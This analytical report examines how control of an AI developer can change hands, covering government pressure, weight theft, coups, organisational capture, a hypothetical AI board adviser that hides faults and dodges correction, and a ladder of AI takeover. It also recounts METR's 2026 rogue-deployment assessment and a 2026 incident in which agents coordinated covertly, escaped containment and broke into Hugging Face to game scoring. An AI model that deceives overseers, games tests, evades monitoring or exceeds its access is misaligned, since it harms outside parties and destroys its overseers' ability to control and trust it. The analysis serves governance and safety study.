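The two attorneys general obtained twenty commitments from OpenAI before they agreed not to object to the restructuring. They can meet members of the non-profit's board twice a year and senior executives every quarter, and they must receive 21 days' notice of any transaction that would change control of the company. They do not control OpenAI, however, because they cannot appoint its directors, set its budget or decide which model it trains next.

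Merger law makes a similar distinction. Under the European Union's guidance, a state does not gain control of a company by acting as a public authority to protect the public interest, as long as its powers have neither the aim nor the effect of giving it decisive influence over the company. A licensing authority therefore does not count as an owner just because it issues licences, but a government can gain control without buying shares.

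As a test, suppose the invented developer's terms of use bar customers from applying its models to mass surveillance, and a ministry wants the developer to drop the ban.

| What the government does | Has the developer changed hands? |
|---|---|
| The ministry threatens to cancel its own contract. | No. The developer can refuse and lose a customer. |
| Parliament passes a law that forbids such bans. | No. The developer has lost control of one term of use but still makes its other decisions. |
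| The ministry obtains a ten-year right to veto the budget, the choice of chief executive and the release of models. | Yes, at least in part. The ministry and the board now share control. |
| Officials move into the offices, take the passwords and give orders to the staff. | Yes, if the arrangement lasts. Whether it is a lawful transfer or a seizure depends on the powers that the law gives them. |

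The hardest cases are threats that the developer can't realistically ignore. If the ministry buys 80 per cent of what the developer sells, cancelling the contract could ruin the developer, so it would be misleading to say that the board is free to refuse. But giving in on one decision shows only that the ministry had power over that decision. If the ministry then uses the same threat to choose the chief executive and decide what the next model should do, it has decisive influence over the whole company, and the developer has changed hands even though its charter hasn't changed.

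An assessor should therefore count the unrelated matters on which the government gets its way, and note how long this continues. The board's opinion of the demands doesn't show whether it could have refused them, because a board may gladly comply with an order it had no power to refuse, or complain about one it could have fought in court.

### Stolen weights

In a sale, the buyer gains roughly what the seller gives up, but when a model's weights are stolen, the developer keeps the original and loses only exclusive possession. It can no longer decide who else uses the model or stop every copy. The thief gains no control over the company.

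Someone who steals a copy of an AI model has in effect taken a non-exclusive licence. As with such licences in merger law, this does not transfer the developer's business. But a thief, unlike a licensee, has no terms to obey and no agreement that the developer might be able to end. Theft can therefore endanger the public more than a sale, even though the company has not changed hands.

Gains and losses need separate entries because they can occur in any combination:

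- If two thieves each make a copy, there are two gains, but the developer had only one exclusive possession to lose.
- If a thief copies the weights and deletes the original and every backup, the developer loses the model and the thief gains it, much as in the theft of a car.
- If a fault destroys every copy, the developer has lost the model and nobody has gained it.
- If someone secretly copies weights that the developer has already published, they gain nothing that they couldn't have had anyway, and the developer loses nothing.

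A theft of weights also takes effect at once, however briefly the thief holds them, because a copy he has passed on may survive even if the police arrest him an hour later. Duration matters much more when someone seizes a company.

### How long a seizure has to last

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011), in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days.

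This definition excludes foreign invasions and popular uprisings, because the perpetrators must belong to the elite within the state. It also excludes lawful removals. OpenAI's directors were insiders who removed a chief executive for less than seven days, but their decision was not even a failed coup, because they had the right to dismiss him.

The invented developer's chief executive could attempt something much closer to a coup. If the other directors vote to dismiss her and she locks them out of the building and the computing systems, she is an insider openly breaking the rules to displace the body that governs the company. If she is still giving orders on the eighth day, her seizure has succeeded by Powell and Thyne's standard.

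Seven days is a convention, and a developer may need a different period. Agents can copy a model or change thousands of permissions in an hour, so a one-day seizure could do irreversible damage. But the board might need three weeks to get a court order, and it would be premature to call the company lost before then. Merger law uses much longer periods because it deals with lasting changes to markets. Under the European guidance, joint control during a start-up period generally counts as transitional only if it lasts no more than one year.

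A *takeover* also requires that the people entitled to control the company cannot readily regain it. A chief executive who keeps control for ten days because the directors are on holiday has seized the company, but has not necessarily taken it over. If she keeps control for ten days after the directors have gone to court, cut off her pay and ordered the engineers to disobey her, the case for calling it a takeover is much stronger. An account of such an event would therefore be more informative if it recorded how many days whoever seized control had held it, and what the people entitled to it had tried by then.

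The requirement that a coup be overt is harder to apply to an AI developer, where an engineer who quietly reroutes the approval of all agents' work may go unnoticed for months. The definition of seizure for a developer should therefore include covert attempts. Time should be counted from when the seizer becomes able to prevail over the board, even if an investigator establishes that date only later.

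### AI-enabled coups

AI could also make it easier to seize power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They regard the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely perpetrators. Someone who seizes an AI developer may therefore be able to use its AI to seize a state.

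Their argument starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers, civil servants and workers can refuse to cooperate, and such refusals have often stopped attempts to take power. If AI systems can do these people's work, a leader may no longer need their consent. The three authors assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can eventually control robots able to replace soldiers. In 2025 they wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

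They identify three risk factors.

*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one person or a small group instead of the institution as a whole. In one scenario, an AI developer replaces senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. Nobody needs to be planning a coup to make this decision.

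An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. The beneficiary would most likely be an executive at a leading AI project, but could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. Forethought said in 2025 that it would be very hard to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, but expected this to become easier once AI systems did most of the development work.

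*Exclusive access* means a few people can use far more powerful systems than anyone else. Rising costs, faster progress by whoever is ahead, or a government decision to merge competing projects could reduce the number of leading developers. Within a developer, security rules could keep most employees from using the best models but exempt the chief executive. Exclusive access can matter even if governments or armies haven't deployed AI systems, whereas the two kinds of loyalty matter most when they have.

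The factors can reinforce each other. A workforce of openly loyal systems would make it easier to introduce secret loyalties, and a secretly loyal system could give good advice to its beneficiary and poor advice to everyone else. Davidson and his co-authors say their argument does not depend on a single leading developer, a particular political system, or whether people succeed in aligning AI.

One objection to the premises is that AI may not become capable enough to help with a coup, at least for a long time. Forethought replies that this is likely enough to happen to justify preparing now, since safeguards have to be in place before AI has that ability. Anthropic's 2026 figures support part of the argument, because they show agents taking over work that gave employees influence. But people still supervise those agents and can refuse to cooperate.

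Armies and governments will probably also examine systems carefully before relying on them. Forethought accepts this but thinks military competition or a crisis could cut the scrutiny short. It may also be hard to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. A coup would not require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

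It is unclear whether auditors could detect secret loyalties. The report acknowledges that detection methods will improve as AI advances, but auditors may have weaker AI systems than the developer they inspect, or too little access to the model and its training data. This argument depends on auditors having fewer resources than the developer, so it is weaker where several developers are about equally advanced and outside auditors have good access.

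Forethought argues that safeguards can help even against a leader who wants power and would try to remove them, because nobody can remove some of them alone, such as government oversight, and others may prevent the leader from ever seeing a clear opportunity to seize power. This seems right for safeguards that require several people's consent to remove, but a rule that the chief executive can quickly change alone offers little protection against that executive.

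Debate over the report has also raised the possibility that, if an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as a human one, preventing human coups could do more harm than good, because a human ruler might end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Suppose an AI takeover does 100 units of harm and a human takeover does 10, and there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover if no human coup occurs. The expected harm is then 20 units without a coup and 10 with a coup that removes all risk from AI.

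The conclusion depends on how much risk remains after the coup. If there is still a 15 per cent chance that AI systems take power, the expected loss is 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 10 = 23.5, which is worse than with no coup. In this example, a coup reduces the expected loss only if it brings the chance of an AI takeover below about 11 per cent. That seems optimistic, because someone who uses AI to seize power against most people's wishes has to trust the AI systems when few people are willing to help supervise them. Many safeguards, such as audits and protecting the weights from tampering, also reduce both risks.

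### What a secret loyalty would change

If the invented developer's agents were secretly loyal to one person, an inspector who read the company's documents would find nothing unusual.

| Layer | What the documents show | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | The same seven directors hold their posts. | One director, or someone outside the company, has more power than the rest. |
| Governing institutions | Four votes can still dismiss the chief executive. | The vote takes effect only if the beneficiary allows it. |
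| Administrative power | The same 30,000 agents have the same permissions. | The agents serve the beneficiary whenever the beneficiary's wishes conflict with the board's. |

Administrative power changes first, because the agents are part of it. The institutions change only as far as the board depends on the agents to carry out its votes. If people can still replace the chief executive's passwords and shut down the agents, the rule about four votes still works. The named leaders may never change, because a beneficiary who already controls the company gains little by announcing it.

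The legal tests help to date the change of hands. If control is an effective possibility of decisive influence, the company changes hands once enough agents loyal to the beneficiary have enough access to defeat the board, even if they have not yet disobeyed it. The board may sincerely report for months afterwards that it is in full control. If the beneficiary has only 300 loyal agents, all of which write advertisements, the beneficiary can embarrass the company but cannot run it, so the company has not changed hands.

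Directors can respond more easily when AI agents are openly loyal to one person than when that loyalty is secret. If all agents openly take orders from the chief executive's office, the directors can see that administrative power has moved there and can demand it back, which they can't do if they don't know it has moved. In both cases the beneficiary may have no right to the power, but the board can consent to the arrangement only if it is open.

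### When the people who seize power lose it to AI

A person who seizes power with the help of AI systems may not keep it. Forethought notes that a coup could succeed for a time with systems that conceal their misalignment, until those systems take power themselves. In a harder case, raised in the debate on the report, the AI systems are practically certain to prevail in the end but find it convenient to keep a human leader in place, and he believes he is in charge. It is unclear whether this is a human or an AI takeover.

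The invented developer's chief executive might use the company's agents to shut out the board in March, then find by September that the agents ignore her. How we classify the March event depends on what she could do at the time.

If she could reliably direct the agents, and stop or replace them even if they resisted, she had control. In that case, the March event was a human takeover and the September event was an AI takeover. They should have separate entries because the board lost control in March and she lost it in September.

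If she never had these abilities, and the agents used her only because banks and courts prefer to deal with a person, what happened in March was already an AI takeover. Like the friend who holds shares for a billionaire, she would formally hold rights that someone else exercised. Her planning the coup doesn't change this, because the person who plans a coup may not end up in control.

Control can also be shared. The chief executive might be able to shut the agents down only by destroying the company, while the agents can lock her out but need her signature to pay for electricity. Each can block the other, and neither can run the developer alone. Calling this simply a human or an AI takeover would be inaccurate until one of them can do without the other.

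The AI takeover should not be dated to March, even if the agents were already bound to win by September. A chief executive whom the shareholders will certainly dismiss at the next annual meeting still runs the company until then, and she can do a great deal with it in the meantime. In March, she or the police might also have had time to shut the agents down. Dating the takeover to March would wrongly suggest that this chance had already gone.

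It is hard to find out which abilities she had. Her own belief is weak evidence. A record of obedience is also weak evidence, because agents that aim to gain power later have a reason to follow orders now. She could test her control by ordering the agents to transfer their access permissions to a system they do not run, and having people check the machines independently. If the agents comply and she can then run the company without them, she was in control on that day. If she never tries this, an investigator may only be able to say that control passed to the agents at some point between March and September.

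## When an organisation is captured

In a *capture*, an interested party steers an organisation away from the purpose it has a duty to serve, while its leaders and rules stay in place. The board of a captured developer keeps the power to decide, which it would lose in a seizure, but the interested party influences how the board uses that power.

Whether influence counts as capture depends on what the organisation has a duty to do. Shareholders who press an ordinary company for higher profits are not capturing it, because earning profits for them is much of its purpose. The same pressure on a charity, or on a developer whose charter puts a public mission first, could be capture.

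### From regulators to whole states

The idea of capture comes from the study of public regulators. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that it works mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. By Stigler's figures, American quotas on imported oil cost the public $5 billion a year, but $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He thought refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner.

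Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Suppose a rule gives ten firms $1 million each and costs 20 million people $1 each. The public loses twice what the firms gain, but each firm has good reason to lobby for the rule, and hardly anyone would spend an afternoon fighting it to save $1. A developer that promises to benefit humanity has even more scattered beneficiaries, while its main investors are few and know what they stand to gain.

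Stigler thought that criticising regulators at the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways made as little sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. The commissioners would behave differently, he argued, only if their support and rewards no longer depended on serving the railways.

*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) extended the idea to whole states, based on a study of how firms influenced governments in the former Soviet bloc. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's later evidence to a South African commission of inquiry, distinguishes state capture from *administrative corruption*, which changes how officials apply the law. A firm that pays an inspector to ignore a safety law is engaged in administrative corruption, while one that pays legislators to write the law in its favour captures the state, even if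 the bribe is small.

A 1999 survey covered nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. In countries where capture was common, the firms that engaged in it grew more than twice as fast as other firms, but firms as a whole grew less than half as fast as those in countries where capture was rare. The survey relied on what managers were willing to report, and it cannot show by itself that capture caused the slow growth.

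Hellman and Kaufmann add that capture can be legal, since people who shape laws can legalise their own influence. Later definitions do not require payment. The World Bank's *State Capture Analysis* includes influence through threats of violence and control over resources, which at an AI developer might be computing power. Elizabeth Dávid-Barrett describes state capture as narrow groups *taking control* of the institutions that make policy. For a company, it is clearer to call that a change of hands, and to keep "capture" for cases where the leaders could still refuse.

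An organisation is sometimes captured by outsiders it has invited in. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency for regional development, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He used the term *co-optation* for bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The Authority won local support by giving established farming interests a part in its agricultural programme, and those interests then turned it against some of its own policies, such as public ownership of the land around its reservoirs. *Missing in Action* (2015), a reassessment of Selznick's work, describes his broader concern as how different interest groups deflect an organisation's goals. A developer that is short of money or computing power runs this risk, because the easiest way to secure either is to offer the supplier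 a stake in the organisation and a role in its decisions.

### Influence that falls short of capture

Suppose the invented developer's charter forbids it from releasing a model before outside testers have had enough time to look for serious faults. The board has set this period at 60 days. An investor with a fifth of the shares wants the next model on sale sooner.

If the investor shows the board that better tools now find the same faults in 30 days, and the board checks this and agrees, the investor has *persuaded* it. If the directors reach the same conclusion through their own review, they have honestly *changed their minds*, even if the result pleases the investor. If the investor offers cheap computing power in return for a two-year licence, and the board accepts because the tests stay as they are, the two sides have *bargained*.

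*Bribery* is a method that may or may not lead to capture. An investor who pays one engineer to falsify one test report has corrupted how the company applies its policy, but the policy remains. If the investor instead pays four directors to keep shortening the tests, the board has been captured. The investor might achieve the same thing without bribing anyone, by making each round of funding depend on shorter tests. If the board agrees every time, although its own staff report that the testers are missing serious faults, this is also capture, and it may be entirely legal.

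### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose capture far too readily. They define it as the process or result by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore provide three things:

1. A *defeasible* account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
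2. Evidence that policy has shifted away from that interest and towards the special interest.
3. Evidence that the special interest intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

For an organisation with a stated purpose of its own, that purpose can take the place of the public interest.

Unless the accuser says what purpose the organisation should serve, "captured" may mean only that they dislike a decision. Some critics consider the public interest too elusive to define, but Democracy Journal (2015) replies that defining it for a regulator is no harder than defining it in any other political debate. Carpenter and Moss ask only that the accuser defend one account of it that others can attack, whether that account rests on the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or the calculations of welfare economists. A developer's charter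 helps, but almost any decision could be said to "benefit humanity". An assessor has to turn such a phrase into a rule that a decision could violate, such as a requirement to delay a release when testers find a serious fault.

Someone who alleges capture without showing a shift may mistake an attempt for a success. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission because, he wrote, it would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railways had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by one potentially interested observer. A memo in which an investor boasts of influence over a board deserves the same caution.

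The shift does not have to be from an earlier policy, because an organisation may have favoured an industry since it was founded, as Stigler thought many regulators had. The assessor then has to ask what the organisation would have done without the industry's influence, a question that Engstrom (2013) warns is difficult.

Almost every policy benefits someone, and if an accuser leaves out intent and causation, anyone who benefits looks like a captor. Large firms stopped calling for changes to American limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them. The economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule can also survive through inertia, public support or a political system that makes change difficult. If the invented developer's board shortens the tests because it has misread a report, the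 investor profits without having captured anything.

Few accusations will pass this test, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. Their best American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, according to Stigler, had allowed no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Even there, they consider proof of the industry's intent and action "elusive". New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* takes this as an admission that probably no case meets the standard without controversy. A strict test suits a serious accusation, but an organisation may still be captured even if the case against it fails the test.

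Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under *weak* capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without it. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Suppose a developer's safety programme would do 100 units of good if nobody interfered. If an investor's influence reduces this to 60, the capture is weak. If the programme instead mainly reassures customers about dangerous models, and its net effect is −10, the capture is strong.

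Stigler wrote mostly about industries that wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Capture can also be *corrosive*, meaning that it weakens rules that cost an industry money. This kind is probably the greater danger at an AI developer, because an investor in a hurry wants fewer tests.

### OpenAI's mission and its investors

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the pursuit of profit is likely to wear down the missions of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term *amoral drift* to describe what can happen to companies with many small shareholders. If a bidder offers to buy such a company and raise its profits by polluting more, each shareholder may dislike the pollution but accept the offer, knowing that one vote will hardly affect the outcome. Directors who foresee this will pollute first to keep bidders away. A company can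 also drift when no one is trying to capture it, because its directors may pollute out of a belief that they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

OpenAI had no such group of small shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* instead blames the employees and suppliers whose pressure brought Sam Altman back in 2023. Despite the chapter's title, their pressure is closer to capture than to drift, because particular people acted deliberately.

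OpenAI's certificate of incorporation stated its purpose as funding AI research whose results would benefit the public. That purpose is too vague to test decisions against, but the partnership agreement for one of its subsidiaries required the partnership to put charitable purposes ahead of maximising investors' profits. A decision to sacrifice safety for revenue would violate that rule.

OpenAI moved from donations to investors' money, and most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left. These changes in funding and personnel are some evidence of a shift, but they don't establish that OpenAI's policy moved away from its mission. To show that, an investigator would need to find decisions that departed from the mission, such as a release that went ahead despite a serious warning, and a reason to think that OpenAI would otherwise have decided differently.

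Intent is the hardest part to establish, because the employees and Microsoft may not have knowingly pushed OpenAI away from its mission. They had a financial motive. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. But the employees could also have believed that OpenAI would pursue its mission better under Altman, so capture is plausible but unproven on this evidence.

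One explanation other than capture is that profitable decisions also serve the mission. OpenAI's founders came to believe that they could not develop AI competitively without much more capital. If a developer can make AI safer only by staying among the leaders, investors who press it to earn more may be helping its mission. An assessor can test this explanation by looking only at decisions where mission and profit conflicted. If the board chose profit in nine out of ten of them, the overlap between the two does not explain its choices.

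Another possible explanation is that the leaders changed their minds. They may have decided that early releases make AI safer because developers learn from how people use it. An assessor could check whether they act on this belief when it costs the investors money. Directors who sincerely think that 30 days of testing is enough will also shorten the tests for a model from which their main investor earns nothing. Adopting the belief a week before a funding deadline would look suspicious, but the timing is weaker evidence because a shortage of money can also prompt an honest rethink.

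The case that investors have captured Anthropic is weaker. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance profit against its mission, so a decision that favours profit may be consistent with its directors' duty, and courts rarely second-guess such decisions. As a safeguard, Anthropic created a trust that would eventually elect three of its five directors. Its trustees serve one-year terms, and its legal advisers say that shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not those who tolerate unsafe and profitable strategies. This explains how investors could capture Anthropic but, like Olney's letter, does not establish that they have.

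### An AI adviser to the board

Suppose the invented developer's board gets all its briefings from an AI adviser. Before each vote, the adviser selects the evidence, sets out the options and recommends one. The directors then debate and vote freely. Over two years, they consider 50 requests to give the company's agents wider permissions and approve 46. A team of engineers later reviews the requests using the original records and concludes that 16 of the 46 should have been rejected. The briefing for each of those 16 had left out a known fault.

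The board's purpose is clear because the charter requires it to keep the agents under effective human supervision. The 16 approvals are a shift away from that purpose, and the omissions plausibly caused them. The directors' sincerity does not rule out capture. Carpenter and Moss discuss *cultural capture*, in which regulators absorb an industry's way of thinking and may not realise it. But they still require evidence that the firms deliberately set out to achieve this, so this case meets their standard only if someone or something intended the shift.

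If an engineer secretly trained the adviser to omit the faults, the engineer is the captor, using the adviser as a tool. But the adviser may have learned to omit them without anyone intending it, if training rewarded briefings that directors found clear and encouraging and listing many faults made a briefing less so.

One could keep the intent requirement and call this case drift. Carpenter and Moss introduced the requirement to exclude drift, coincidence and mistakes, and a side effect of training seems to belong with these. Keeping it also means that "capture" remains an accusation against somebody who can answer for it. But the verdict would then depend on whether an AI system has intentions, which may be impossible to establish, and a developer could always deny that its system has any. Intent can be hard to prove even for human organisations. Singh and Reuel, for example, could not clearly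 tell whether AI companies undermine the power of states deliberately or as a side effect.

The alternative is to replace intent with a systematic tendency to move decisions in one party's favour. Some definitions of capture already leave out intent. Lawrence Baxter, writing about financial regulation, defines capture as one interest group's "heavily disproportionate influence" to the improper disadvantage of others. But a systematic tendency alone is too broad a criterion, because a spreadsheet with a faulty formula that made every request look safe would then count as having captured the board.

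An adviser might differ from a spreadsheet in how it responds to correction. Once an engineer repairs the formula, the spreadsheet's error disappears. Suppose the board orders the adviser to list every known fault, and it complies but begins to describe the serious ones as minor. If the board then bans such descriptions, the adviser puts the serious faults on page 90. When the adviser keeps finding new ways to reach the same result, the pattern is hard to dismiss as a coincidence or a single mistake. This pattern largely fills the role of intent in the Carpenter–Moss test, and, as in Chin and colleagues' account of agents, nobody has to decide whether the adviser is conscious.

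Capture also requires a party that gains. If the adviser's briefings consistently lead to wider permissions for agents that run on the same weights as the adviser, those agents are a plausible beneficiary. If the briefings only make board meetings shorter, a beneficiary is hard to name, and "drift" is the better word, however persistent the tendency is.

It therefore seems best to keep the intent requirement for people and, for AI systems, to accept an adaptive tendency with an identifiable beneficiary in place of intent. The label affects how the board should respond. If the adviser has drifted, engineers can correct its training and may reasonably use its help to check the result, but if it has captured the board, the engineers should not rely on anything it reports about its own correction.

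In either case, the directors still control the company as long as they can get a reliable briefing from their own engineers and vote against the adviser's recommendation.

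## When AI systems take over a developer

A board misled by its AI adviser can no longer turn to its own engineers for help if AI systems also control what the engineers see and whether the board's orders take effect. The company may then have suffered an *AI takeover*, a takeover in which AI systems gain control.

No publicly known incident meets this definition. But in 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into computer systems together, and an assessor needs a way to describe how close such an incident came to meeting it.

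### A ladder from disobedience to takeover

The distance between an agent that ignores an instruction and agents that run the company can be divided into five rungs.

| Rung | Criterion | Leaders | Governing institutions | Administrative power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disobedient agent | An agent exceeds its instructions or permissions, and staff can stop it by ordinary means. | Unchanged | Unchanged | Slightly less reliable |
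| Rogue deployment | A set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. | Unchanged | Unchanged | Some computing power no longer serves the company |
| Lasting foothold | Agents, or their means of access, survive a high-priority attempt to remove them. | Unchanged | The rules stand, but an order to remove the agents has no effect | Staff cannot recover part of the computing systems |
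| Control of a function | Agents decide the outcome of work such as training or security, and the people in charge of it cannot reliably overrule them. | The head of the function leads it in name only | The rules for that function no longer take effect | The function has passed to the agents |
| Control of the developer | Agents can prevail over the board on the most important matters, and the board cannot readily regain control. | The directors may keep their seats but lead in name only | Votes take effect only if the agents allow it | Most of it has passed to the agents |

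An agent at the invented developer might delete a failing test instead of repairing it. An engineer restores the file and restarts the agent, and nothing else has changed. If 200 agents that no person started are running on spare machines, that is a rogue deployment. The board still governs the company, but the company is paying for work that nobody asked for.

If staff find those agents, make removing them the top priority and still fail, the agents have a lasting foothold. The board should decide beforehand how long staff have to remove them, perhaps seven days. A stored password that lets agents back in a month later is also a foothold, even if no agent is running in the meantime.

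Some of a developer's functions matter much more than others. Agents that control training can shape every later version of the developer's models, and agents that control security can decide who gets access to the machines and which alarms reach a person. At the highest level of control, agents have decisive influence over the whole company, which is the test merger law applies to human buyers.

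The rungs describe what agents can do, not what they are trying to achieve or how much harm results. Apollo Research's grades of loss of control cover the harm. The rungs also don't depend on what share of the agents refuses to cooperate, because ten agents with the right access can do more than 10,000 without it.

Agents need not go through these stages in order. For example, a developer may put agents in charge of security and find two years later that nobody can overrule them. The developer has then lost control of a function without having had a rogue deployment.

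### METR's assessment of four developers

The best outside evidence about the lower rungs comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The companies also provided private information about how they used and monitored AI.

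The ladder's criterion for a rogue deployment is METR's definition. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR found that AI agents could finish some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

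Most of the evidence on motive came from agents that cheated on hard tasks. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives an example in her Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra*. A model that METR was testing accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then spent a few hours trying to break into METR's systems to restore the service.

To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had been able to read the researcher's notes, as it usually can with a model's. METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

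METR judged that in early 2026 agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the arrangement. Companies could redact private information, and could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

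The definition of a rogue deployment also excludes agents that do harm while running with human knowledge and permission. For example, an agent assigned to test the next model might conceal that model's faults. This would not count as a rogue deployment, though it might do more damage than one. METR's finding therefore provides little evidence about agents that undermine a company through the work it has given them.

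### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two months after METR's report, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, and relied on keeping the agents away from the internet and from each other. Most of the activity came from agents running on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

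Signs of trouble appeared well before July. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet use. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the internal service that supplies them with software. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

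The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. Staff then discovered the intrusion, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, but the leaders in charge of the response did not realise that agents had been cooperating. Testing resumed on 7 July.

By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. The best account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra, both of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to this investigation, roughly 1,200 of them used the main board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

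OpenAI's account of the damage covers three groups of systems.

| Whose systems | What the agents reached | What stayed intact |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 production servers, with full control of at least one machine; four private code repositories; credentials and limited internal data | The software in service, because Hugging Face never adopted a change that the agents proposed to its code |
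| OpenAI | Administrator access to the internal software service and to one research cluster; some internal credentials | Customer data and the working of OpenAI's products |
| Other companies | One user's account at a storage company; one customer's application at Modal, a cloud company | The companies' own platforms, as far as OpenAI could establish |

Hugging Face noticed first, and disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same intruder. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

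OpenAI began stopping the tests and rebuilding the cluster as soon as it had investigated the alarm. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July they reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. That was ten days after the alarm that led to the full response and more than a month after the alarm of 27 June.

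Many of the agents' tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring software did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

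OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The administrator access of 19 July is the most important event for judging whether AI systems could take over a developer, but OpenAI is the only source for it.

### Where the incident belongs on the ladder

Hundreds of agents disobeyed, so the incident clearly reached the bottom rung, but it is less clear whether it included a rogue deployment. People had started the agents and given them tasks, so the agents had permission to run, but nobody had authorised what they did together. If every deployment launched by a human counts as authorised, 700 agents can attack another company for days without being rogue, whereas if any unauthorised act makes a deployment rogue, the term also covers an agent that deletes a test without permission.

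The best test seems to be whether agents can keep running without the people who started them. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents constantly took into account how much computing budget they had left, and that until 13 July they apparently lacked the permissions to start more agents. By this test, they were an authorised deployment that had gone out of control. The agents of 19 July may have had those permissions, but she does not claim that they used them.

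Staff cut off the agents' access on 5 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. On 19 July, agents running on a different model came across material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators again, without any agent having to keep running in between.

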